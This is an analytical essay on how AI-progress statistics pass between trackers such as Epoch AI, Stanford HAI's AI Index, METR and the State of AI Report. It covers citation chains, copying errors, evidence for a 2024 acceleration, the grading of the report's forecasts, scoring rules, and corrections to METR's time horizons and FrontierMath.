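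Stanford HAI prints "Source: Epoch AI, 2026 | Chart: 2026 AI Index report" under its chart of notable models by country. The first name identifies who supplied the data, and the second who drew the chart. Other charts in the same chapter credit Cloudscene, a data company, for the number of data centres, and Artificial Analysis for scores on a mathematics test. For its estimates of training emissions, Stanford HAI names the AI Index as a source, and only the section's introduction mentions that the calculation uses Epoch AI's data on individual models.

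The next step is to open the dataset and find the right version. Epoch AI offers its database as a spreadsheet, which changes so often that the year "2026" isn't enough to identify a copy. Stanford HAI gives the exact date of its copy in a footnote, and the footnote also distinguishes the first version of the chapter from the revised one.

Opening the data can also reveal changes that the source line doesn't mention. In a table of capability scores, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United Kingdom and the United States. Stanford HAI credits the United Kingdom with only one model from 2025, even though Google had 14. So Stanford HAI probably didn't just copy Epoch AI's country labels. It may have reassigned DeepMind's models when it merged the laboratory with Google in its data.

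The last question is who measured what. Epoch AI may never have tested a model on its notable list. The developer may have reported a record score, Epoch AI's staff may have judged the model notable because of that score, and Stanford HAI may then have counted the model. An error by any of the three would affect the chart.

### One count on its way through the press

The count of notable models by country shows how much information a figure can lose when others repeat it. Epoch AI calls its list "non-exhaustive" and publishes the criteria for inclusion. The body of Stanford HAI's AI Index reduces the criteria to three examples but warns that the list is not a census. The takeaways at the front of the report, which far more people read, omit the criteria and the warning and say that the United States produces more "top-tier" models. That term suggests a judgement of quality, but a model can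 qualify for the list by having a million users.

The day after publication, The Korea Times (2026) reported the count as a national ranking, with South Korea third at five models, up from fourth the year before. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline*, South Korea had one model in the previous year's edition, as did Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia, so the four countries tied for fourth.

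The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) left out more of the ranking's context. It reports 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones without mentioning Epoch AI, the criteria or the warning. It also wrongly reports that China's count had doubled from 15, a figure from the 2025 edition. In the single copy of the data behind the 2026 edition, China's count fell, so its 2024 figure there must have been above 30.

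The same Next Web article also misreads an 80% fall over the last year in the number of AI specialists moving to the United States. It reports that 80% of the whole decline since 2017 came in that year, but the true share is about half. It also compares a 2023 gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on unnamed benchmarks with a 2026 gap of 2.7% in Arena ratings. These are different measures, so the comparison can't show how much the gap has narrowed.

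Later documents carry the figures further from their source:

- Fudan University gives the United States 61 "top-tier" models in 2023 and 40 in 2024. These come from two editions, and the 34% drop between them is partly an effect of backfilling. In the latest edition the world total fell by 18% over the same period.
- United Nations University repeats the counts of 50 and 30, which Stanford HAI has since revised.
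- Money Today (2026), reporting in August on South Korea's claim to be one of the top three AI powers, refers to Stanford University's "Notable AI" list "released last January". Stanford HAI published the report in April, and the list is Epoch AI's.

Journalists sometimes name the supplier of their data. In 2025, the Asia Business Daily credited Epoch AI with the raw data and explained in *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* that Stanford HAI refers to Epoch AI's list when compiling its own. A reader who knows this won't count a place on both lists as two separate honours.

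### Who takes data from whom

The table shows the main documented flows of data from four suppliers to three of the best-known users. An empty cell doesn't prove that no data pass between that supplier and user.

| Supplier | AI Index 2026 | State of AI Report 2026 | Our World in Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Notable models, training compute, chips, computing capacity | Falling cost of a given benchmark score; open mathematics problems solved | Notable and large-scale models, training compute, FrontierMath scores |
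| METR | | Investigation of an attack by AI agents, with Redwood | |
| Artificial Analysis | Scores on a mathematics test | Ranking on the Intelligence Index | |
| Arena | Gaps between countries and between open and closed models | Ranking by people's preferences | |

Epoch AI appears in every column, and sometimes in several parts of one report. The AI Index's policy chapter describes advanced model development as concentrated in a few countries, and Stanford HAI lists Epoch AI among that chapter's sources. The research and development chapter also uses Epoch AI's data and gives much the same description, so the agreement between the two chapters is only weak confirmation that the description is correct.

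The users also supply data to one another. For example, Our World in Data gets McKinsey's survey of companies through Stanford HAI's AI Index.

Epoch AI also uses data from other trackers. It takes its time horizons directly from METR's analysis, and its data page still lists Papers With Code, a now-closed site that matched research papers with their software and benchmark results, as a source for its model list. If Papers With Code and Epoch AI both described an older model as state of the art, Epoch AI might have taken the claim from that site.

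Circular citation occurs when publications cite one another for a figure that has a single origin, so that it seems independently confirmed. This can easily happen by accident because trackers share data. For example, an older Epoch AI page lists an Our World in Data article on the history of AI among the works that use Epoch AI's database. Someone who checked Epoch AI's figures against that article would be comparing them with data from the same source.

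Copying can also introduce errors. *METR Task Horizon Growth*, a teaching page, credits METR but gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 8,239 minutes, or 137 hours. METR's figure, as Epoch AI records it, is 137 minutes, or 8,239 seconds. The page's figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 are also 60 times too large, so its maker evidently read seconds as minutes.

This error is hard to notice from the trend, because multiplying every horizon by 60 doesn't change the doubling time, and the page's figure of seven months looks normal. A reader would catch it only by comparing the page with METR's original numbers or by doubting that a model could do 137-hour tasks in 2025.

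There seems to be no documented case of a widely quoted AI-progress figure with no traceable source, but one in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, comes fairly close. The newsletter says that new American models grew to "close to 2,000 in 2025" and credits the AI Index and Epoch AI, but doesn't say which list of models it used. The number most likely comes from Epoch AI's full database, which includes thousands of models that aren't notable. It can't be a count of one year's releases, because the chart's title calls it cumulative. It also can't be a count of notable models, because the top band on Stanford HAI's map of notable models released from 2003 to 2025 ends at 640.

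### When two charts count as independent evidence

Two charts can be independent in one respect but not in another. A useful test is to name a specific mistake and ask whether it would affect both.

When charts share data, almost any mistake in that data would affect all of them. Poleg's chart and Epoch AI's page of time horizons both reproduce METR's results, so a faulty METR task would distort all three, and together they provide only one measurement. The copies can still differ from METR in how they explain it. On its page, Epoch AI says that a model's duration depends on the longest task the model can complete, which isn't how METR defines a time horizon.

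Shared benchmarks allow more checking. If two laboratories separately run the same mathematics test on the same model, their agreement is good evidence that neither made a mistake in running it. Errors in the answer key could still distort both results, as could a developer having trained the model on the questions.

Shared assumptions are the hardest to spot, because two charts may have no data or questions in common. Their makers might both assume that one number can describe a model's ability, or both choose tasks that a program can score. Anthropic's internal index is a partial example, since it uses mostly different tests from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but runs on code adapted from Epoch AI.

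Some invented numbers show how much independence matters. Suppose that if AI progress really sped up, a chart would show a bend 90% of the time, and that if it didn't, a chart would still show one 20% of the time. Someone who starts out undecided should be 82% confident in a real acceleration after seeing one bend:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82

A second, fully independent chart with a bend would raise that to 95%:

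0.9² / (0.9² + 0.2²) = 0.95

If the second chart is a copy of the first, the figure stays at 82%, and ten more copies wouldn't change it.

### Did progress really speed up in 2024?

The best-known claim that depends on this kind of agreement is that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 8, 2024, and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. In resampled data, the two lines beat a single line about 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the statistical criterion.

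Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons, which began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Others have treated the similarity as corroboration. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay about METR's January 2026 update, uses the ECI as a "sanity check" on METR's faster trend.

The two results agree only roughly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the ECI's bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which excludes METR's date of October 2024. But METR's date is also uncertain, and a 40% speed-up is within the ECI's interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

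Sceptics reply that a single measurement artefact could explain the bend in both lines. Around 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers were also creating many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the areas where those models are strongest. The new tests distinguish more sharply between models of similar ability than the older ones do. On this view, the ECI rose faster partly because its mix of tests had shifted towards the new models' strengths.

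METR's task suite might have a similar join. Its shortest tasks are single steps, while the longer ones require many steps in a row. Suppose that a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%. Its score on single-step tasks rises by five points. On tasks with 20 steps, where every step has to succeed, its score rises from 12% to 36%:

0.90^20 = 0.12

0.95^20 = 0.36

Steady improvement could therefore look like an acceleration once models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

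The argument about the ECI is plausible, but only if the method's assumptions fail. Epoch AI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so sharper tests shouldn't bend the line by themselves. They would if, for example, a single ability couldn't describe both older models and reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the index moved to a new statistical method in November 2026, after the acceleration analysis. The new method still assumes a single ability, so the change doesn't resolve the objection.

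The timing weakens the argument about METR's tasks. The two kinds of task meet at roughly one minute. In METR's original results, GPT-3.5 had a horizon of 36 seconds and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of more than five minutes. The leading models therefore passed that point about 19 months before the bend that the change in task type is supposed to explain. They would still have failed some short tasks after that, so the transition wasn't instant, but 19 months is a long delay.

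Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's scale between two and 30 minutes, which makes horizons grow too quickly in that range. The leading horizon went from about five minutes to 30 between March 2023 and October 2024, just before the bend. Correcting for the flat stretch would reduce the estimated growth before October 2024 and make the acceleration look larger rather than smaller.

Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026 with two more measures. One is an index of mathematics tests, and the other uses WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

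| Measure | Did it accelerate? | Tests shared with the ECI | Assumptions shared with the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizons | Yes | Separate task suite | S-shaped curve, one ability per model |
| Mathematics index | Yes | FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME | S-shaped curve, one ability per model, same two reference models |
| WeirdML index | No | WeirdML | S-shaped curve, one ability per model |

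The mathematics index adds little independent support, since it shares two of its main tests with the ECI. METR's horizons add more, because a faulty question in the ECI wouldn't affect them.

WeirdML fits both explanations. It separates models less sharply than many newer tests, so the sceptics would expect no bend. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect.

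An artefact may have exaggerated the ECI's acceleration, but it probably doesn't account for all of the speed-up in both measures. The more serious limitation, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that all three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Their agreement is good evidence that progress sped up on that kind of problem, but it reveals very little about anything else. Another chart of coding scores wouldn't help much. It would be more useful to give models from 2022 onwards the same set of tasks that experts have to grade, though many of the older models are no longer available to test.

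## Publishing forecasts and grading them

People still disagree about whether AI progress sped up in 2024, partly because they chose their tests after seeing the data. Forecasts avoid this problem because a forecaster must commit to a claim before anyone knows the outcome. The State of AI Report, which otherwise relies heavily on other organisations' data, has included forecasts in every edition since 2018.

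### How the authors grade

Each edition of the State of AI Report includes six to ten forecasts for the following twelve months. According to the report's page on its accuracy, each forecast should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but many are vaguer. Benaich and Hogarth (2018) began their first list in *State of AI* by forecasting that a laboratory in China would make "a significant research breakthrough", but didn't explain what would count as significant.

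The next edition grades each forecast as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. A partial means the forecast was right in direction but failed a specific condition. For example, the event might have been larger or smaller than predicted, or the trend might have appeared at a different company.

As of the 2026 edition, the record stood at 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses out of 69 graded forecasts. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. The last column of the table below gives partials full credit.

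| Year of forecast | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% | 75% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% | 67% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
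| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The three rules differ only in the credit c that a partial receives:

score = (hits + c × partials) / forecasts graded

For the 2025 forecasts, this gives

c = 0: 2/10 = 20%

c = 0.5: (2 + 2.5)/10 = 45%

c = 1: (2 + 5)/10 = 70%

On full hits, 2025 is easily the worst year in the record. With full credit for partials, it ties with 2023 and 2024.

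The report's publishers haven't always counted partly correct forecasts the same way. By mid-2026, 59 forecasts had been graded. The accuracy page then gave a score of 59%, "counting partials as half credit". The State of AI Report's scorecard gave 66% "with partial credit" for the same forecasts, which is the result of counting each partial as a full hit. Air Street Press (2025), the publishing arm of Benaich's firm, counted only full hits when it announced a score of 5/10 for the 2024 forecasts.

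The accuracy page also has a table that breaks down the record by topic, but as of July 2026 the topics add up to 57 forecasts instead of 59. One hit and one miss are absent. The scorecard lists one forecast under "Talent" and another under "Tools", categories the table doesn't include.

Those two forecasts make little difference to the total, but a single forecast can change a topic's score a lot. Geopolitics and investment scored lowest, at 38% each, with only four forecasts per topic. If one miss in either had been a hit, that topic's score would have been 63%, the same as research.

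### Four verdicts checked against events

In 2020 Benaich and Hogarth forecast that the chipmaker NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of Arm, a British chip designer. According to the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, NVIDIA and Arm's owner, SoftBank, ended the deal in February 2022 because of regulatory challenges. That made the forecast clearly correct, but Benaich and Hogarth had already graded it as correct in October 2021, when the deal had missed its deadline and regulators were still investigating. The grade came four months too early if the forecast meant that the deal would never go through, but not if it meant only that the deal would not close within a year.

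One clear miss was the 2024 forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. According to the State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. One company, Figure, raised over $1 billion of that, but the forecast would have been wrong even without its round, since the 2025 total would still have been close to $2 billion. The post-mortem attributes the rise to investors' willingness to pay for a possible breakthrough long before there was much evidence of demand, and leaves open whether the robots will succeed commercially.

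The most disputable "partial" grade is for a forecast about data centres. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) forecast that local opposition to them would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 midterm or governors' races. The first half came true. Benaich cites a Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data centre, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant, and a count showing that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 projects in one quarter.

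Benaich could not grade the second half when he published the 2026 edition on October 8, because the election was on November 3. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) later judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A partial grade therefore looks reasonable under the authors' definition, but a strict grader would call the forecast a miss because it joined two claims with "and". The report's website lists it among "The Calls We Got Right", with a note that the published grade was partial.

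In 2018, Benaich and Hogarth forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductor companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They graded the forecast a miss in 2019, but changed the grade to "Yes" in the 2022 edition, on a slide headed "better late than never". They cited the US CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories but stops recipients from expanding in China, and its effect on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Air Street Press later wrote that it "took us a few years to be proven right".

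The chip forecast was a good guess about the direction of policy, but it should still be graded as a miss, because without a deadline a forecaster could wait indefinitely for almost any trend to arrive. The authors accept this, and the accuracy page still describes the forecast as a miss. In their second review in 2022, they also changed the grade of a 2020 forecast about defence start-ups from "No" to "Yes", but the totals for 2020 still match the original grades.

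### Generous hits

The accuracy page advises readers to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion" because the authors grade their own forecasts. Some full hits deserve more suspicion than the partial ones.

| Year | Forecast | Evidence for the hit | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First dense model with 10 trillion parameters | Microsoft demonstrated that it could train models of up to 32 trillion | The evidence is a demonstration of capacity, not a finished model |
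| 2021 | A small model matches the 90.88% record on ImageNet with a tenth of the parameters | MaxViT scored 89.53% with 475 million parameters, against the record-holder's 2.44 billion | It fell short of the record and had about a fifth of the parameters |
| 2022 | Over $100 million goes to dedicated AI alignment organisations | Anthropic raised $450 million | Anthropic also develops and sells AI models |
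| 2023 | An AI-generated song enters the Billboard top 10 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 | One song reached number 27 in Germany, and another had succeeded the year before | The German chart isn't one of those named, and no position is given for the earlier song |
| 2023 | A large AI company acquires or builds a company making chips for running AI models | Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft kept developing their own chips | The original forecast was only about an acquisition |

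The ImageNet case fits the authors' description of a partial almost exactly, because the model approached a threshold without crossing it. Regrading all five hits as partials would lower the strict score from 48% to 41% and the half-credit score from 57% to 54%.

The chip-company forecast is the most serious of the five, because the accuracy page includes a promise never to edit a forecast's wording after publication. The 2023 wording, preserved in the prediction-market question *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*, was that a large AI company "acquires" an inference-focused chip company. When Benaich graded the forecast in 2024, the wording had become "acquires or builds". The scorecard now acknowledges the change. According to the report itself, the big technology companies were continuing to build chips, so the broader version was probably already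 true when the forecast was published. Traders in the prediction market had put the chance of an acquisition at 31%.

The same edition used partials for forecasts that it was too early to grade. One was that the authorities would investigate a generative AI company over misuse during the 2024 US election. No part of this forecast had come true, and Benaich's reason for the partial was "Not yet, but there's still time."

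Some grades are too harsh. The authors marked a forecast about Apple and on-device AI as a miss, though they describe it as the right trend with the wrong protagonist. Their definition of a partial includes "the right trend through the wrong actor", so the forecast should have been graded a partial. The grading looks inconsistent rather than biased in the authors' favor, and an outsider who regraded all the forecasts might well reach a similar total.

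### Whether any forecasts went missing

There is no sign that the forecasters quietly dropped bad forecasts to improve their record. The 2018 and 2021 editions each list eight forecasts, and the record has eight for each year. The authors count 78 forecasts in all, of which 69 have grades and nine are open until 2027. The 2021, 2022 and 2024 editions print grades for 26 forecasts, and these also match the current totals.

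The 69 forecasts are not all independent tests, however. The *State of AI Report* predicted trouble for AI chip start-ups in both 2021 and 2022, and was wrong both times for much the same reason. Air Street Press' *Welcome to the State of AI Report* lists "doom for semis start-ups" among the misses for 2022.

### What a hit rate leaves out

According to its introduction, the scorecard lets the authors check their "calibration". A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. The State of AI Report doesn't attach probabilities to its forecasts, so nobody can check its calibration. Getting 48% right would show serious overconfidence if the report had given each forecast an 80% chance, but too much caution if it had given each a 25% chance.

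The forecasters reply that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of their forecasts concern rare events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. This is a fair point, since someone who predicted every year that nothing unusual would happen could get a higher score and tell readers very little. A record of bold forecasts with published reasons is more useful, and much more useful than the usual unchecked commentary.

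But the forecasters also choose how difficult their forecasts are. The difficulty varies a lot, yet each forecast counts equally in the total. One correct forecast from 2023 was that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments, which would come true if little changed. A failed forecast from 2021 was that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion. A year later it was worth about $165 billion.

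The authors think their best forecast, judged by difficulty, was their 2024 prediction that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 on reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 did so within about three months. That speed could mean the forecast was impressively early or fairly safe. If the authors had stated a probability, readers would know which they believed at the time.

Whether a forecast came true and whether its author judges it true are also separate questions. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021) explicitly asked forecasters to predict the authors' judgment. The authors judged four of the eight predictions true, including the one about ImageNet. A forecaster who expected them to grade generously could have done better than one who knew only about AI.

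### The author's investments

Benaich, who makes and grades the forecasts, also invests in the industry. Benaich calls the report independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it, but investments are also a financial interest. In the 2026 launch essay, Benaich discusses Wayve's driving simulations, Odyssey's models for controlling robots and Profluent's protein design, and discloses investments in all three companies, as well as in Sereact and Black Forest Labs.

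Earlier editions had similar overlaps. In 2018 the authors declared interests in companies including NVIDIA and Alphabet. The 2021 edition disclosed that Hogarth was an investor in Anthropic, and it also forecast that Anthropic would become a "third pole" of research on artificial general intelligence. A year later the authors graded that forecast a miss, despite Hogarth's investment.

Disclosure has not always been so specific. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an article about the 2025 edition, notes that Benaich acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them. The choice of forecasts may be a greater risk, since predicting that a company will do well gives the company publicity even if the prediction is wrong.

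### Scoring forecasts with probabilities

The simplest improvement would be to publish a probability with each forecast. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which for one forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

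The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

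In this invented example, two forecasters assess the same four events:

| Event | Happened? | A's probability | A's score | B's probability | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 3 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.06 | | 0.26 |

If A and B had published the four events as predictions without probabilities, each would have a record of two hits and two misses. The Brier scores show that A could tell the likely events from the unlikely ones, while B did slightly worse than someone who said 50% every time.

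The State of AI Report's record can't be converted into a fair Brier score. If every forecast were treated as certain and partly correct forecasts counted as failures, the score would be 36/69, or 0.52. That is much worse than the 0.25 that comes from assigning 50% to every forecast, but the report's forecasts were surely not all meant as certain.

Comparing each forecast with the base rate, which is how often similar events normally happen, would test the authors' defence about rare events. Suppose that 5% of comparable acquisitions collapse in a year, and a forecaster gives one deal a 30% chance of collapsing. If it does, the forecaster scores 0.49 and the base rate scores 0.90, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the forecaster scores 0.09 and the base rate scores 0.0025. Over many such forecasts, the forecaster scores better than the base rate if more than 17.5% of the deals collapse.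 The authors could publish a base rate beside each forecast, though choosing the comparable events takes judgement too.

Outside graders would deal with the doubtful hits. Ideally, two of them would grade each forecast independently, using its original wording, before seeing the author's verdict. Each part of a multi-part forecast should have its own probability and grade, and grading should wait until after the event in question. The data-centre forecast would then have produced one hit and one verdict in November.

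Numerical forecasts take less judgement to grade. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts of benchmark scores with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Readers can see the size of each error without deciding what counts as partly correct. Even so, Epoch AI later raised the result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error in the median forecast of 60%.

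Longer deadlines would help with forecasts of trends that arrive late. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) reviews forecasts about robotics, AI and spaceflight that Brooks made in 2018, with dates up to 2050. If Benaich and Hogarth had given their chip forecast one probability for 2019 and another for 2022, readers could have credited them for the direction while still counting the error in timing.

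None of this would quickly show how skilled a forecaster is. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made ten independent forecasts a year, each at 70%, would get five to nine right in 92% of years. A single year's score, such as the two hits for 2025, would therefore be weak evidence of skill unless it was extreme.

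## Correcting figures after publication

Published figures on AI progress often change, sometimes after people have used them to grade forecasts or write articles. A tracker's staff may change a number for four different reasons. Readers need to know which reason applies to judge whether they can still use the old number.

| Reason for the change | Example | Was the old figure right? | What readers need |
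|---|---|---|---|
| Someone found an error | METR's faulty curve-fitting | No | Both figures, the cause, and what else it affected |
| New information improved an estimate | DeepSeek disclosing R1's training cost | It was a reasonable estimate | The new evidence, and whether the new figure is within the old range |
| The definition changed | Epoch AI raising its citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 | Yes, under the old rule | Both rules, the date, and past figures recalculated |
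| A new instrument replaced the old one | METR moving from TH1 to TH1.1 | Yes, on the old tasks | Results for the same models on both |

METR (2026) handled its change of task suite well. For seven models, it listed the horizons from both suites, their confidence intervals and the percentage change.

A tracker can also make several kinds of change at once. When Stanford HAI corrected South Korea's count of notable models, it switched to a newer copy of the whole database, so readers could not separate the correction from ordinary backfilling.

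### METR's regularisation mistake

METR's best-documented error was in the curves from which it reads time horizons. Until March 3, 2026, its software chose each model's horizon h and slope β to maximise

C × fit − β²

where "fit" is the sum that measures how well the curve matches the model's results. Statisticians call a penalty such as β² regularisation, and they often use it to stop a curve from following noise. Here it favoured flat curves whether or not the results supported them. A larger C gives the results more weight relative to the penalty. METR had set C to 10 and raised it to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. Keeping the term was simpler than rewriting the code.

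The penalty raised some horizons and lowered others. It applied only to the slope, so the curve still had to predict the right overall number of successes (after weighting). A flatter curve predicts fewer successes on short tasks, so it has to predict more on long ones. The steep and flat curves therefore cross at some task length t0, where both give the same log-odds of success, L:

L = β(log h − log t0)

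log h = log t0 + L/β

A smaller β raises the horizon of a strong model, which succeeds more than half the time at the crossing point and so has a positive L. It lowers the horizon of a weak model, whose L is negative, and leaves the horizon unchanged if L is zero.

In this invented example, the curves cross at two hours and the penalty reduces the slope from 0.60 to 0.55.

| Success on two-hour tasks | 50% horizon, correct slope | 50% horizon, with penalty | 80% horizon, correct slope | 80% horizon, with penalty |
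|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (strong model) | 12.5 hours | 14.7 hours | 74 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 25% (weak model) | 19 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

Alexander Barry's note for METR describes the same pattern in the real data. The penalty generally lowered 80% horizons, with the largest effect on earlier models. Removing it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' 50% horizons less.

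According to Cotra, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 14.5 hours when published on February 20, and the correction lowered it to about 12 hours, a fall of 17%. The upper bound of the confidence interval fell by a third, from nearly 98 hours, as Aigazine reported at the time, to 66.

The correction barely changed the trend. Measured from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, the time horizon doubles every 4.4 months using the original figure for Opus 4.6 and every 4.6 months using the corrected one. Raising GPT-4's horizon by 10%, to allow for the fix's effect on a weak model, still gives 4.6 months. The doubling times METR published in January, such as 131 days for models since 2023, came from curves that included the penalty, so they are probably slightly too short.

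The 17% error was worth correcting, even though it is small compared with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because it shifted the strongest models' horizons in one direction and the interval did not account for that shift.

Regularising the slopes was defensible, but METR was wrong to pull them towards zero, since there was no good reason to do so. Barry also considered a penalty that pulls each slope towards the average for all models. The stronger Barry made that penalty, the better the curves predicted held-out results. At its limit, the penalty gives every model the same slope, which is the shared-slope version.

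### Who heard about it

METR announced the correction in several places but explained it fully only in Barry's note later in March, which gives the formula, the cause and the size of the effect. METR's log entry for March 3 is a single sentence about "a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", with no figures. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists "a modelling error correction" and links to a post on X. Neither the log nor the note includes the name of the person who found the mistake.

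Even Cotra, who works at METR, did not update every number in an essay published two days after the fix. The essay gives the new figure for Opus 4.6, with a footnote on the old one, but another footnote gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 5 hours 20 minutes, the figure from January. By October, METR's data file listed it as about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Mixing old and new figures distorts comparisons between models. Opus 4.6's horizon was 2.7 times Opus 4.5's before the correction and 2.4 times after it. Dividing Cotra's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 by 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 mixes old and new figures and gives 2.25, which understates Opus 4.6's lead.

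Publications less closely connected to METR often didn't include the correction. Aigazine's article still gave 14.5 hours in late May, almost three months later. MindStudio's *Time Horizons Benchmark Numbers Are Understated by ~35%*, an article on a software company's blog, claims that using one slope for all models raises the published horizons by 35%, but in Barry's analysis that change lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about 30%. The writer may have confused the 50% horizons with the 80% ones, which Barry's alternatives mostly raise.

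Corrections are easier to carry over when a tracker copies figures automatically. Epoch AI copies METR's time horizons directly, so it can pick up a correction by refreshing its data, whereas an article that quotes the old figure stays wrong until someone edits it.

### A benchmark with errors in 42% of its problems

A much larger correction concerned Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, it found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI later estimated how much of the benchmark the models of the time could solve. It assumed an error rate of 10%, to be cautious, and concluded that another 20% of the problems were probably too hard for them.

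Both estimates of the error rate were far too low. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that corrected scores would come after a human check. A month later it released version 2 and put the share of problems with errors at 42%. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, staff corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

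Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch AI posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. We would expect this if errors in the old answer key had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, gives the most striking example. GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4, the hardest part, before the correction and 72.5% after it. The article attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems, and a rough calculation supports this:

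- Tier 4 originally had 48 private problems, so a score of 35% means 17 solved.
- Version 2 has 41 private problems, of which up to 12 are corrected ones and at least 29 were sound all along.
- If all 17 successes were on 29 sound problems, the model solved 59% of those.
- At the same rate on the corrected problems, its new score would also be about 59%.

The correction would then account for about 24 of the 37 percentage points. The rest could come from different test settings or from chance, since each problem is worth more than two points.

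Epoch AI retested only some models, so many others have only an old score. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the Epoch Capabilities Index adjusts for this by treating the highest possible score on version 1 as 57% for Tiers 1–3 and 60% for Tier 4, and rescaling the old scores to match. If a model was tested on both versions, the index uses only the new score. Rescaling GPT-5.5's old Tier 4 score would give 59%, but it scored 72.5% when retested. If other models gained as much from retesting, those with only old scores will look somewhat too weak compared with the retested ones.

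METR's time horizons are now one of the index's 59 inputs, so a mistake at METR can affect the index as well.

The old FrontierMath scores also appear in documents that Epoch AI doesn't control. The 2026 AI Index, published two months before version 2, gives 31.3% as the best result on the hardest tier. Epoch AI's rescaling would make that about 52%. The survey forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 also concerned the uncorrected test. It was close to the actual score of 40.7%, but the rescaled score is about 71%, so the forecasters may have been much less accurate about how much mathematics the models could do than about the published score.

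### What Epoch AI's changelog records

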